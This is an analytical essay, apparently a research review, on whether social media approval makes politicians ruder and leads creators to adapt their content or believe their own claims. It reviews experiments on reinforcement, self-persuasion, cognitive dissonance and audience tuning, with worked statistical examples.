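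Users on the conservative right increasingly shared tabloid articles about climate change. Malkamäki and Gronow estimate that 34% of those active in a three-month period in 2015 posted at least one. This share rose to 44% around the 2019 election and was still 41% in late 2022, while in the other two blocs it stayed between about 12% and 16%. The researchers see this as consistent with tabloids tailoring their coverage to a conservative audience, but accept that their data don't show editors adapting. They recorded which outlets people linked to, not whether the outlets' coverage changed. The figures would look the same if conservatives had simply discovered that they liked the tabloids as they were.

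### Do politicians learn to be rude?

Politicians are easier to study than most creators because their posts stay public for years and each post shows how many likes and shares it received. Researchers can therefore study which kinds of posts get rewarded and whether politicians then post more of them.

Audiences seem to reward attacks on the other political side. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word that referred to the opposing side, such as the name of one of its politicians, was associated with about 67% higher odds of the post being shared. These words predicted sharing more strongly than any other type of language the study measured, including emotional words. On Facebook, posts about opponents attracted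 "angry" and "haha" reactions, while posts about the author's own side attracted "love".

Mentioning opponents isn't always hostile, though. One of the most shared posts from the liberal outlets announced that President Trump had been impeached, which would have been big news however it was worded. More importantly, Rathje and colleagues studied what audiences share and did not test whether those who wrote the posts responded by mentioning opponents more often.

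Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, used software to score 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019 on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a reader would be more likely to find the tweet rude. The average rose from 11.8 to 14.5, an increase of 23%. Most tweets were still fairly polite.

Part of the increase in rudeness came from ruder people joining Congress or tweeting more. But when the researchers compared each politician's tweets with the same politician's earlier ones, at least two thirds of the yearly increase remained, so individual accounts also became ruder.

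Over the same period, rude tweets drew increasingly more engagement than polite ones. The researchers estimate that a tweet at the rude end of the scale got about twice as many retweets as one at the polite end in 2009, and nearly 15 times as many in 2019. For likes, the ratio grew from 1.3 to nearly 8.

To see whether politicians responded, Frimer and colleagues used the fact that rudeness paid better at some times than at others, even for the same person. They divided each account's history into blocks of 50 tweets and fitted a model of this form:

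rudeness of next 50 tweets = a × rudeness of last 50 + b × reward for rudeness in last 50

The reward is how steeply likes rose with rudeness across a politician's last 50 tweets. The estimate of b was clearly positive for both likes and retweets, which means that politicians became ruder after their rude tweets had done especially well compared with their polite ones, even allowing for how rude they already were. Brady and colleagues found a similar pattern in the outrage of ordinary users.

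This is still a Granger test, but it suits the question better than the one on YouTube because it links each account to the reactions its owner could see. It can't rule out that events caused the changes in both likes and tweets. During a government shutdown, for example, angry tweets may win more likes because people are angry, and politicians may then write more of them because the shutdown continues. Tweets about Trump explained some, but not all, of the rise in rudeness.

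The researchers also checked whether politicians had become ruder offline. Speeches in Congress did not become ruder between 1995 and 2020, and neither did presidential debates between 1976 and 2016. This suggests that something about Twitter was responsible, perhaps the visible counts of likes or the ease of insulting someone who isn't in the room.

Politicians may have drawn the wrong conclusions from their likes. Frimer and colleagues showed tweets to people outside Twitter and found that these people preferred the tweets with fewer likes. Rude tweets probably get more likes because they reach far more people. People often retweeted them because they were entertaining, without approving of them. If 10,000 people see a polite tweet and 3% like it, while 100,000 see a rude one and only 1% like it, the politician gets 300 likes for the polite tweet and 1,000 for the rude one, even though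 people who saw the polite tweet were three times as likely to like it.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Feinberg, one of the researchers, warns politicians that rudeness hurts their careers because people who notice it don't want to hear more from them. A politician who treats the number of likes as a measure of support would be wrong about what voters think.

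Some politicians may know that most readers dislike insults but use them anyway to get attention or donations. Many politicians also have staff who write tweets for them, so an account can become ruder because an aide has been watching the engagement numbers, without any change in the politician's own opinions or manners.

### What if creators have to guess what the algorithm wants?

Creators respond to the reactions they can see, and also to their beliefs about the ranking system, which they can't see. Researchers call these beliefs folk theories, meaning the explanations that ordinary users come up with for how a technology works. *Whoever needs to see it, will see it* (De, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that folk theories affect which subjects creators choose, what tone they take and even how they build their sentences.

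Researchers interviewed 14 people who make TikTok videos telling viewers that if they are seeing the video, it was meant for them. Some of these creators believe that God or a spiritual force works through TikTok's algorithm to bring each message to the person who needs it. One told viewers that she had left out hashtags, the labels that help people find a video, so if it reached them anyway, God must want them to hear it. Creators also said they made these videos spontaneously, by intuition, because they thought chance played a large part in who would see them.

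Beliefs like these are hard to disprove. A creator can assume that a popular video reached the people who needed it, and that a video with only 40 views perhaps reached the 40 who needed it most. The creator can then keep making the same kind of video for a long time without learning from the view count that the theory is wrong.

Other creators used the same "this is a sign" format to promote back exercises, Instagram advice and holidays on an island in Michigan. A viewer or a researcher with a large collection of videos would have trouble telling from the format which creators think the algorithm carries divine messages and which use the phrase because it gets attention.

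Professional journalists make guesses about the algorithm too. Ertuna and Aşik (2025), in *Journalist YouTubers*, interviewed 14 prominent Turkish journalists who had moved to YouTube from newspapers and television, where the government controls most of the large outlets. YouTube gave them more freedom, but their income now depended on rules they could not negotiate or fully understand. Many said they censored themselves and adjusted their content to stay visible and keep earning. One, a former television host who had lost his job after criticising the government, said, "You transform into someone that algorithms favor."

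These journalists described strategic adaptation in their own words, which is more direct evidence of motive than any count of posts. However, people can report only the changes they have noticed in themselves. When these journalists avoid a subject, they may also find it hard to say how much they fear losing reach and how much they fear the state. Turkey imprisons journalists, and in June 2025 police arrested Fatih Altaylı, one of the country's most popular journalists on YouTube, over remarks in a live broadcast.

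Many creators worry about shadow bans, in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling them. A creator can come to believe in a shadow ban that doesn't exist. Suppose three of Ines's food videos in a row get fewer views than usual, and she suspects that YouTube is punishing her for the word "poison". By definition, about half her videos get fewer views than her median video. If views rise and fall at random, any three in a row have a one in eight chance of all falling below the median. If she posts one video a week, this will happen to about six sets of three consecutive videos a year, even if YouTube never does anything to her.

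Ines then replaces "poison" with "harmful". Her next video has an even chance of beating her usual figure, and if it does, she will probably credit the new word. She might avoid "poison" for years, and warn other creators against it, because of a rule that never existed. She could also be right, but she can't tell because she can't see how the ranking system treated her videos.

This kind of self-censorship is easy to miss in studies that match posts with the reactions they received. If Ines decides not to make a video because she expects YouTube to show it to few people, there is no post or reaction to study. Researchers can learn about her decision only by asking her or by comparing what she publishes with what she had planned to say.

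## Does approval change private belief?

Few experiments have both varied the approval people get and asked them in private what they believe. In experiments around 1960, students who won a debate or got a good grade moved toward the position they had argued for, but they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. A 2022 experiment that protected privacy much more carefully found no clear effect. Another 2022 experiment found that getting Likes for sharing a negative story about a politician made people think worse of that politician, but only if the politician belonged to the other party.

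### Getting a friend to say "I think"

In *The Control of the Content of Conversation* (1955), the psychologist William Verplanck tested whether approval affects conversation the way food affects a rat pressing a lever. Seventeen students each held ordinary conversations with one or two people, 24 in all, most of them friends or roommates. None of the 24 knew they were in an experiment. They talked about whatever came up, including vacations, Marxism and Liberace. The students counted how many of the other person's statements began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe", and disguised their marks as doodles.

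In most of the conversations, the student gave no reaction to opinions for the first ten minutes. For the next ten, the student agreed with every opinion or repeated it back in different words. For the last ten, the student disagreed with every opinion or stayed silent. The median share of statements that were opinions rose from 0.32 to 0.56, then fell back to 0.33. With seven other speakers, the student agreed, went silent and then agreed again, and the share went from 0.57 to 0.30 to 0.60, so the passage of time can't explain the changes. All 24 speakers gave a larger share of opinions when they got approval, and none seemed to realise why. Verplanck adds that someone he had told about the experiment tried it on him, and that it worked without his noticing.

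The students' approval changed only what speakers said. The students approved of every opinion, so a speaker who praised Liberace got the same encouragement as one who mocked him, and approval could not push anyone toward a particular view. Speakers may have voiced opinions they already held, or put "I think" in front of remarks they would have made anyway. Nobody asked them what they believed. The effect also wore off within ten minutes after the approval stopped, as one would expect if their beliefs had not changed.

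Even as a study of speech, the experiment has a weakness because the students who counted the statements knew what result their teacher expected. They also used their own standards for what counted as a statement, and only one of them made a recording. Verplanck denied that his students had made up the data and doubted that their expectations had much effect on the counts, but he accepted that checking this would require repeating the experiment with tape recorders.

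### Winning a debate

To test whether approval changes beliefs, researchers have to approve of one side of a question and not the other. In 1957, the psychologist William Scott had students argue against their own views in debates. He then told them they had won or lost by a vote, but he had arranged the result beforehand. The winners' views moved toward the side they had argued, while the losers' views did not change significantly.

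Thinking of arguments cannot alone explain why the winners' views changed more than the losers'. Both groups had spent time thinking of arguments for a position they disagreed with, which can change a person's mind even without applause. Scott also fixed the votes in advance, so the winners were not simply the students who had argued with more conviction. He returned to the subject in *Attitude Change by Response Reinforcement: Replication and Extension* (1959).

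Grades seemed to work similarly. Bostrom, Vlandis and Rosenbaum (1961), in *Grades as reinforcing contingencies and attitude change*, measured university students' views on several issues, had them write essays defending positions on these, and gave the essays good or poor grades at random. Good grades reinforced the positions the students had defended, but poor grades or no grade did not.

These experiments suggest how internalisation could begin. If Ines makes a video calling cereal poison mainly to see what happens, and it does very well, she may become a little more convinced that cereal is poison. But unlike a like on a video, a debate vote or a grade is a verdict on the quality of an argument. A student who gets a good grade for defending a position has some reason to think the case for it is stronger than it first seemed, and may have changed their mind for that reason, whether or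 not they enjoyed getting the grade.

### Is approval a reward or a clue?

The psychologists Insko and Cialdini developed this idea in 1969 to explain experiments in which an interviewer said "good" whenever a participant's answer favored one side of an issue. They proposed that participants infer the interviewer's opinion from the word "good", and that those who like the interviewer then move toward that opinion, much as they might if the interviewer had stated it.

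Ostrom and Goldstein, in *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others’ attitudes* (1970), tested whether saying "good" gives away the interviewer's opinion. They used data from 90 women at Ohio State University, each of whom answered 12 questions about pay television from a man posing as another student. To make each woman like him, the researchers gave her a fake questionnaire on which most of his answers matched hers. The questionnaire also showed a third of the women that he strongly favoured pay television and another third that he strongly opposed it. The rest learned nothing about his view.

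The interviewer said "good" either after every answer in favour of pay television or after every answer against it. The women later judged him to be more favourable to pay television if he had rewarded favourable answers, even when they had already read his supposed opinion. His approval therefore changed their second-order beliefs, in this case their beliefs about his opinion, as Insko and Cialdini had assumed. This alone does not show that the women changed their own minds.

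Whether approval works as a reward or as a clue could matter a great deal on a ranked feed. Suppose Ines learns that the ranking system showed her cereal video mostly to people who were already alarmed about food. If she changed her mind because thousands of comments seemed like evidence, she now has a good reason to change it back. If she changed it because the praise felt good, learning about the audience might make little difference, since the praise would feel much the same. Telling creators what kind of audience saw their posts would therefore protect them better if approval works as a clue than if it works as a reward.

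Participants may also guess the purpose of an experiment and give the answers they think the researchers want. Ostrom and Goldstein asked each woman the same question about pay television before the interview and again just after it, and the interviewer himself handed her the second questionnaire. A woman who had heard him say "good" several times might well have given the answer he seemed to want, out of politeness. The debates and essays are open to a similar objection, because students who state a view, argue about it, receive a verdict and then face the same question again have a fair chance of working out the purpose.

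Verplanck's speakers could not have been obliging him in this way because they didn't know they were in an experiment. But he was interested only in behaviour. In *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962), he argued that researchers should judge whether conditioning has occurred from changes in behaviour, not from what subjects say about it. Researchers who study private belief can't follow this rule because they have to ask people what they think. The best they can do is collect anonymous answers some time after the approval, without making it obvious that the questions are connected to it.

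### Two strangers comment on eating meat

Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*, designed an experiment in Leipzig to test a theory that people gradually come to believe whatever earns them approval. Participants first completed an anonymous online survey about humans and animals, rating 23 statements from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The researchers were interested in only one statement, "The killing and eating of animals is part of human nature," which they chose because opinions on it were spread fairly evenly along the scale.

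Most participants then came to a computer laboratory, where the researchers told them, falsely, that they would exchange opinions in anonymous groups of three. Each participant rated the statement again, supposedly for the other two to see, and had five minutes to type an explanation. The sound of other participants typing made it seem as if the others were writing replies. The computer actually picked two comments at random from a list of 20, half of them supportive and half critical, so each participant saw two supportive comments, two critical ones or one of each. A control group did not go to the laboratory.

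Everyone later completed a second anonymous survey online, within 14 days of the laboratory session for those who had attended one. Participants couldn't see each other's answers and had nothing to gain by giving one answer rather than another, so this survey is a much better measure of private belief than a form handed over by the interviewer.

The researchers predicted that support would strengthen people's original opinions, criticism would weaken them, and one comment of each kind would have no effect. None of these predictions was confirmed. The table shows each group's average rating of the statement, for the 229 people with complete data.

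| Comments received | People | First survey | Second survey | Average change | Standard deviation of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 57 | 45.8 | 46.1 | +0.3 | 22.9 |
| Two supportive | 37 | 49.2 | 46.4 | −2.9 | 28.3 |
| Two critical | 54 | 53.9 | 50.3 | −3.6 | 24.0 |
| One of each | 81 | 37.0 | 30.8 | −6.3 | 23.6 |

The only group with a statistically significant change was the one that got mixed comments, which the researchers had expected to stay put. But a significant change within one group doesn't show that the comments caused it. For that, the group has to have changed by more than the control group did. The mixed group fell by 6.3 points and the control group rose by 0.3, so the difference is 6.6 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, follows from the numbers in the table:

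standard error = √(23.6²/81 + 22.9²/57) ≈ 4.0

The difference is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 14.5 points to a rise of about 1.3, so the data are consistent with either a large effect of mixed comments or none.

The groups also started from different positions. Before receiving any comments, people in the mixed group rated the statement 37.0 on average, compared with 45.8 in the control group and 53.9 in the group that later got two critical comments. Random assignment sometimes produces gaps like this by chance. Still, the mixed group contained more people who already rejected the statement, and their opinions might have changed differently over the following weeks even without any comments.

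Another problem is that the control group never went to the laboratory. The other participants stated and explained their opinion there to what they thought were two strangers, which could have affected them whatever the strangers replied. Comparing only the people who went to the laboratory is a fairer test of the comments. The mixed group's rating fell by only about three points more than those of the other two laboratory groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

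These averages are a poor test of the predictions about support and criticism. Support should move people who agree with the statement up the scale and people who disagree down it, and these shifts would cancel out in an average. Sarközi and colleagues therefore analysed the 120 people who started below 50 separately from the 109 who started at 50 or above.

In the control group, people on both sides moved about 7 points toward the middle. This is probably regression to the mean, in which people whose first answer was extreme partly by chance tend to give a less extreme answer the next time. The effect of comments was therefore estimated relative to the control group. Among people who got support, those who disagreed with the statement moved 1.8 points toward disagreement, as predicted, but those who agreed also moved toward disagreement, by 2.7 points. The results for criticism were also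 mixed. It moved people who agreed 0.9 points toward disagreement, as predicted, but it moved people who disagreed 3.6 points in the same direction, although it was predicted to make them less sure. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Mixed comments (one compliment and one criticism) seemed to push both supporters and opponents of the statement about 9 points toward disagreeing with it, compared with the control group. These differences were not significant either, and it's hard to see why mixed comments would have this effect on both sides.

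Sarközi and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses failed, but still conclude that feedback influenced private opinions and that the type of feedback mattered. The comparison with the control group is too uncertain to support these conclusions. In every group, including the control group, people's two answers differed by an average of 15 to 18 points. Some of this difference may reflect imprecise use of the slider rather than a change of opinion.

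The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of approval on belief, either. With a standard error of 4, it would miss a true difference of 8 points about half the time. The feedback was also very weak, only two comments from strangers whom participants would never meet. The researchers suspect that changing an opinion people really care about would take more frequent feedback from more people. Creators can get thousands of comments a week for years, some from fans they know by name.

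### When feedback tells people who they are

Feedback may more easily change what people believe about themselves. In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011) studied identity shift, in which people come to see themselves the way they present themselves online. They asked 212 students to write about their friends, families and activities as if they were either outgoing or shy. The students were supposed to pick true examples from their lives that fitted the role.

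Half of the students posted their answers on a public blog, and half submitted them privately to a computer program. Some students in each group then received feedback that confirmed the role they had played. On the blog, the feedback came from a laboratory assistant who followed a script and posed as a psychology graduate student at another university. For the private group, it came from the program, which supposedly analysed personality but gave every student the verdict that matched their instructions. Finally, all the students rated their own personalities on ten scales.

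Without feedback, students who had played an outgoing person rated themselves about 0.4 points more extraverted, on an 11-point scale, than students who had played a shy one. With feedback, the gap was 1.1 points. The researchers concluded that feedback magnifies identity shift. Their main test was statistically significant, but it combined the effect of feedback with the effect of playing a role. Based on the published averages, feedback alone widened the gap by 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. The researchers had predicted a wider gap, but this difference could fairly easily be chance.

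The students rated themselves immediately after the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether any difference lasted until the next day. The researchers also had no ratings from before the experiment and could only compare one group with another. The supposed experts told students that they were outgoing or shy, which isn't the same as approving of them for it. A student who trusted the experts would have had good reason to believe them.

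The computer program's feedback seemed to affect students at least as much as the graduate student's did. The gap between the two roles was 1.2 points among students who got the program's feedback, compared with 0.6 among those who used the program but got no feedback. The feedback didn't make students think their writing was more public, so it didn't work by making them feel watched. They may have regarded the program as a more objective judge. If so, a confident summary written by software could influence how creators see themselves, even if no viewer had reached the same conclusion.

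Later experiments tested this on social media. Walther, Lew and colleagues describe one by Carr and Foreman in *The effect of social approval on perceptions following social media message sharing* (2022). People wrote about themselves in Facebook status updates, and their self-image changed more when others commented. In another experiment, Carr and Hayes asked people to present themselves as either very loyal or not very loyal to a brand. Their assigned role didn't affect how much they identified with the brand, but they identified with it more if others confirmed what they wrote than if others contradicted it.

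This second result is odd if approval makes people believe what they have said, because people praised for sounding lukewarm about a brand should then become more lukewarm. If confirmation instead made everyone feel closer to the brand, it may simply have improved their mood. Mood and self-esteem can change without any change in what a person believes, so experiments that vary feedback and measure self-esteem, such as *A comparative study of state self-esteem responses to social media feedback loops*, can't show whether approval changes belief.

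### Likes for sharing a scandal that never happened

The 2022 experiment by Walther and colleagues comes closest to the situation of an ordinary creator because participants used their own Twitter accounts and received approval as Likes. The researchers invented news stories about fictional politicians in California. In one, a politician turned up drunk at a children's hospital and mocked the patients' handmade masks. In another, a politician donated a million dollars for protective equipment. Some participants read that the politician was a Democrat, and others read that the politician was a Republican.

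Each participant read two positive or two negative stories. A control group of 129 people only chose which of the two was more important. The other 493 people retweeted the story they had chosen and added a few words encouraging others to read it. Twenty research assistants, who had removed their university's name from their profiles, gave each retweet 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 Likes over the next hours or days. These are small numbers for a professional, but most people would notice them. The researchers asked 25 Twitter users about their recent posts, and 83% of those posts had received one Like or none.

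Five to seven days after the retweet, participants rated the politician on qualities such as honesty and competence. People who had shared a story and got no Likes from the researchers rated the politician about the same as people who had only read it, so sharing alone had no detectable effect. But the more Likes people got for sharing a negative story about a politician from the other party, the worse they thought of that politician. According to *‘Liking’ is Believing*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, the effect was limited to stories of this kind.

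This is better evidence that approval affects private opinions than anything in the older experiments. The researchers assigned the Likes at random, predicted this pattern beforehand, and waited several days before asking for opinions in a questionnaire that other Twitter users couldn't see. Another 346 people dropped out before finishing the first part, some of them because they had become suspicious, so the results may apply less to sceptical people. But the researchers handed out Likes only after the first part, so these dropouts can't explain why people with more Likes gave harsher ratings.

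However, participants had to look up and record how many Likes their retweet had received in the same questionnaire in which they rated the politician. Someone just reminded of 20 Likes may have rated the politician more harshly than they would have a day later, when they were no longer thinking about the number. The delay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how long the effect lasts. The main result is also about how people judged the politician, which is not quite the same as whether they believed the story. Someone can think a politician is dishonest and still doubt what happened at the hospital.

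The politicians were fictional, so participants had no opinion of them before the experiment. Likes may have helped form an impression or kept a bad one from fading, which is probably easier than overturning a view someone has held for years. Likes also had an effect only when participants were already inclined to think badly of the politician. A Democrat who got 20 Likes for sharing a story that flattered a Republican did not think more highly of the Republican as a result. On this evidence, approval may be able to strengthen a prejudice but not reverse it, whereas Scott's winners had moved toward a side they originally opposed.

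A pilot test hints that the Likes worked more as a reward than as a clue to what others thought. The researchers showed 424 other people tweets with between 0 and 20 Likes that linked to early versions of the stories. These people read a story and rated the politician without sharing anything, and the number of Likes made no significant difference to their ratings. If Likes mattered mainly as a clue to what others thought, they should have influenced these readers too. Perhaps Likes change people's minds only when the Likes are for something they posted themselves. But the pilot analysis did not account for which party the readers supported, so it could easily have missed an effect that appears only when people read bad news about the other side.

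## How can saying something lead a person to believe it?

If Likes change people's minds only when their own posts receive them, then speaking may make people readier to believe what they said. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described another change that could have a similar result. In some of these accounts the audience hardly matters, because people can talk themselves into a view alone, but in others it matters a great deal. The accounts therefore differ on what a creator will believe after the feedback stops, or after she finds out who was watching.

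### Arguing one side

Suppose Ines has to fill a ten-minute video with reasons why cereal is dangerous. She searches hard for those reasons and barely looks for evidence that it is safe. When she later wonders how dangerous cereal is, most of what comes to mind is what she collected for the video. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and it doesn't require audience approval. Feedback matters because it affects which case she argues. The cereal video did well, so she makes the same case again the next week.

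Debating tournaments offer a clean test of self-persuasion because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and filled in a survey just before they spoke.

Debaters estimated the probability that each of several factual statements was true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. In a debate about freedom of movement in the EU, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Finally, they divided money between a neutral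 charity and one whose cause matched one side.

Before they knew the topics, debaters on the two sides had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, those proposing the motion gave factual claims that supported it a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that the proposing side would win elsewhere. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both sides seem to have moved about equally, so a typical debater's factual beliefs shifted by three or four points. Donations did not clearly differ between the sides before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards.

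Debaters might have exaggerated on the survey to seem committed to their side, so the researchers paid them for accuracy. A debater who gave a statement probability r won a prize with this chance:

chance of winning = 1 − (R − r)²

R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who answers 70% has a 91% chance of winning the prize if the statement is true and a 51% chance if it is false. Under this rule, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. At the two online tournaments, the prize was sometimes 5 euros and sometimes 50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but that drop could be due to chance.

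Listening to the other side for an hour did not clearly narrow the gap in factual beliefs either. After the debate the gap was 5.1 points, not significantly smaller than before. At the online tournaments, about four fifths of it remained the next day, although the debaters had argued about something else in between. These debaters all filled in the later survey before hearing who had won, whereas Scott's debaters shifted significantly only if he told them they had won. Approval may therefore add to a change that arguing has already started.

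On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, so one-sided preparation may not be the whole explanation. These estimates are rough because nobody randomly assigned the number of arguments.

Most debaters had probably never thought about how the British answered a survey on Schengen, so they had little existing belief to overcome. Debaters with more experience shifted only about half as much on the facts, though just as much in confidence. But Ines argues the same side every week, while a debater argues one side for an hour and may argue against similar ideas that afternoon, so we can't tell from the tournaments whether small shifts add up over a year.

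### Explaining one's own behaviour

People may also change their minds to make sense of something they have already said. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people find it uncomfortable to know things about themselves that don't fit together. Someone who believes the cereal is fine but has called it poison in public is in this position. A good reason for having said it, such as a large payment, reduces the discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith express the idea roughly like this:

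dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the weight of everything that conflicts with the statement, and C is the weight of everything that justifies it. If D is 4 and a small payment adds a C of 1, dissonance is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If a large payment raises C to 12, dissonance falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. Ines can't unsay what she said, but she can reduce the conflict by deciding that the cereal really is dangerous. Because a small reward leaves more dissonance, it should change her belief more than a large one.

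To test this, the researchers had male students at Stanford spend an hour on dull tasks, such as loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. An interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment later asked how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had not told anyone the tasks were fun rated them −0.45 on average. The average was −0.05 among those paid $20 and +1.35 among those paid $1.

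Each average comes from only 20 students. The researchers excluded 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. Some had become suspicious, but others had refused the job or told the next participant the truth, so the averages leave out some of the students least willing to lie.

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that discomfort wasn't needed to explain such results. According to his self-perception theory, people often have only a vague sense of their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who sees a student praise a task for $1 will suppose that he liked it, but if he was paid $20, the onlooker will suppose that he wanted the money. Ines might notice that she has made a dozen videos about poisonous food for almost no income, and conclude that she must be seriously worried about it.

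If either theory is right, a struggling creator may be more likely than a rich one to come to believe her own exaggerations. Nicholas Perry could tell himself that he behaved as he did on camera because it made money, but Ines can't explain her exaggerations that way.

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of the payment, because someone who freely chose to say something has less of an excuse for it. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories. Some students wrote in favor of a policy most of them hated, usually higher tuition fees, and believed that a university committee would read their arguments. Others wrote about different policies. The table shows average support for the policy on a nine-point scale.

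| What students wrote | Reminded they could refuse? | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Rise in support for the policy | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | Yes | 6.5 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| Arguments for the unpopular policy | No | 4.4 | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Ideas about other policies | Yes | 6.9 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Writing in favour of the policy did affect their attitudes. Students who had done so with a reminder were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to the policy than those who had written about something else. They still disliked it, rating it 2.6 out of 9 on average. The 1983 experiment the project was based on had reported a difference of 2.4 standard deviations between free and less free writers, but it had only ten people in each group.

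Critics pointed out that even students who got no reminder rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that in nine earlier studies the supposedly unfree group felt even freer, yet researchers treated the results as support for dissonance theory. They agree that their experiment doesn't disprove the theory, since it tested only one method. The experiment also can't show whether small payments change beliefs more than large ones, because the laboratories didn't compare the two.

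People's attitudes still change slightly after they write arguments they disagree with. Bem's theory has trouble explaining why these writers felt more conflicted than the others. But discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change, because among students reminded of their freedom, those who felt worst while arguing for the policy ended up liking it least, though students who had changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort. A simpler explanation is that students persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, as the debaters did. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

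### Matching a listener's opinion

A listener can influence how a speaker remembers the facts. In 1978, the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave people a short text about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. For instance, someone who almost never changes his mind could be persistent or stubborn. Participants described the man so that a listener could identify him. The listener supposedly knew the man and either liked or disliked him.

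After reading a text about a man, people described him more kindly to a listener who liked him. When they tried to recall the text, even two weeks later, they remembered it as more favorable to him too. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, note that memory did not change this way in people who expected to write a description but never wrote one. The change depended on people putting the description into their own words, not just on knowing the listener's opinion.

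Echterhoff and colleagues then tested whether the listener's reaction matters. They had 65 students in Cologne write descriptions, and ten minutes later told them that the listener either had or had not recognised the man. Raters who did not know what each student had been told scored the students' memories from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Among students told that the listener had recognised the man, the average was +0.84 if the listener liked him and −0.63 if the listener disliked him. Among the other students, the averages were +0.16 and 0.00, so the bias had almost disappeared. The students had finished their descriptions before they got the feedback, so it must have affected what they did with their own words afterwards.

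In a second experiment, students adjusted their descriptions whether the audience was a fellow student or a trainee hairdresser, but their memories clearly followed only the fellow student's opinion. They also trusted the fellow student more as a judge of people, which may partly explain the difference.

Whether speakers come to believe what they say also depends on their motives. In *Shared Reality*, Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) describe an experiment in which researchers paid some people to suit their description to the listener and told others to exaggerate for fun. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than usual, but neither group's memories were biased. Higgins and colleagues conclude that speakers come to believe what they said only if they were trying to reach a shared understanding with someone they trusted.

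If this applies to creators, a cynic who tells fans whatever pays is fairly unlikely to come to believe it. Ines would be more likely to believe what she tells her commenters if she respected them and wanted to work out the truth about food with them. Dissonance theory also suggests that a large payment makes people less likely to change their beliefs, but the two accounts differ on listeners the speaker doesn't trust. Under dissonance theory, agreeing with such a listener should create more dissonance and therefore more change, but in these experiments it produced less.

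Several listeners who agree may also have more influence than one. When German students wrote for Turkish listeners, whom they would normally trust less, their memories moved further toward the listeners' opinion if three people shared it than if only one held it. A ranking system that gathers like-minded viewers can give a creator an audience that agrees in the same way.

An experiment in China, *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025), found the effect both online and offline. When the listener's attitude was negative, the bias was larger online.

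However, these participants were all describing a stranger they had no opinion about. Remembering a text with a slant also differs from holding a conviction. Ines, by contrast, already had a view of processed food before she read her first comment, and she can look up the facts again at any time.

### Mistaking viewers for the public

Ines could also reach a false belief by reasoning sensibly from a misleading sample. Suppose she calls for a ban on a food additive and has no idea how many people would agree. A hundred people see the video, all of them say what they think, and 80 approve. If she started out treating every level of public support as equally likely, and takes her viewers to be a random sample of the public, her best estimate is:

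estimated support = (80 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 79%

By the same reasoning, she can be 95% sure that the true figure is between about 71% and 87%. But suppose only 40% of the public would support a ban, or two supporters for every three other people. If the ranking system is six times as likely to show the video to a supporter as to anyone else, her viewers will include twelve supporters for every three others, which is 80%.

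More data would only make Ines more certain of the wrong answer. With 8,000 approvals from 10,000 viewers, her estimate would be 80%, with a margin of error below one percentage point. Knowing that her viewers are unusual helps only if she knows how unusual they are. If she guesses that supporters were twice as likely as others to see the video, she will halve the odds from 4:1 to 2:1 and conclude that 67% of the public agrees. To get the right answer, she would have to know that supporters were six times as likely to see it, and only the platform could tell her that.

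Ines may also take this agreement as evidence that the additive is dangerous. This would be reasonable if thousands of people had looked into it separately. It is much less reasonable if the ranking system chose them because they liked similar videos, or if most of them learned about the additive from the same few channels.

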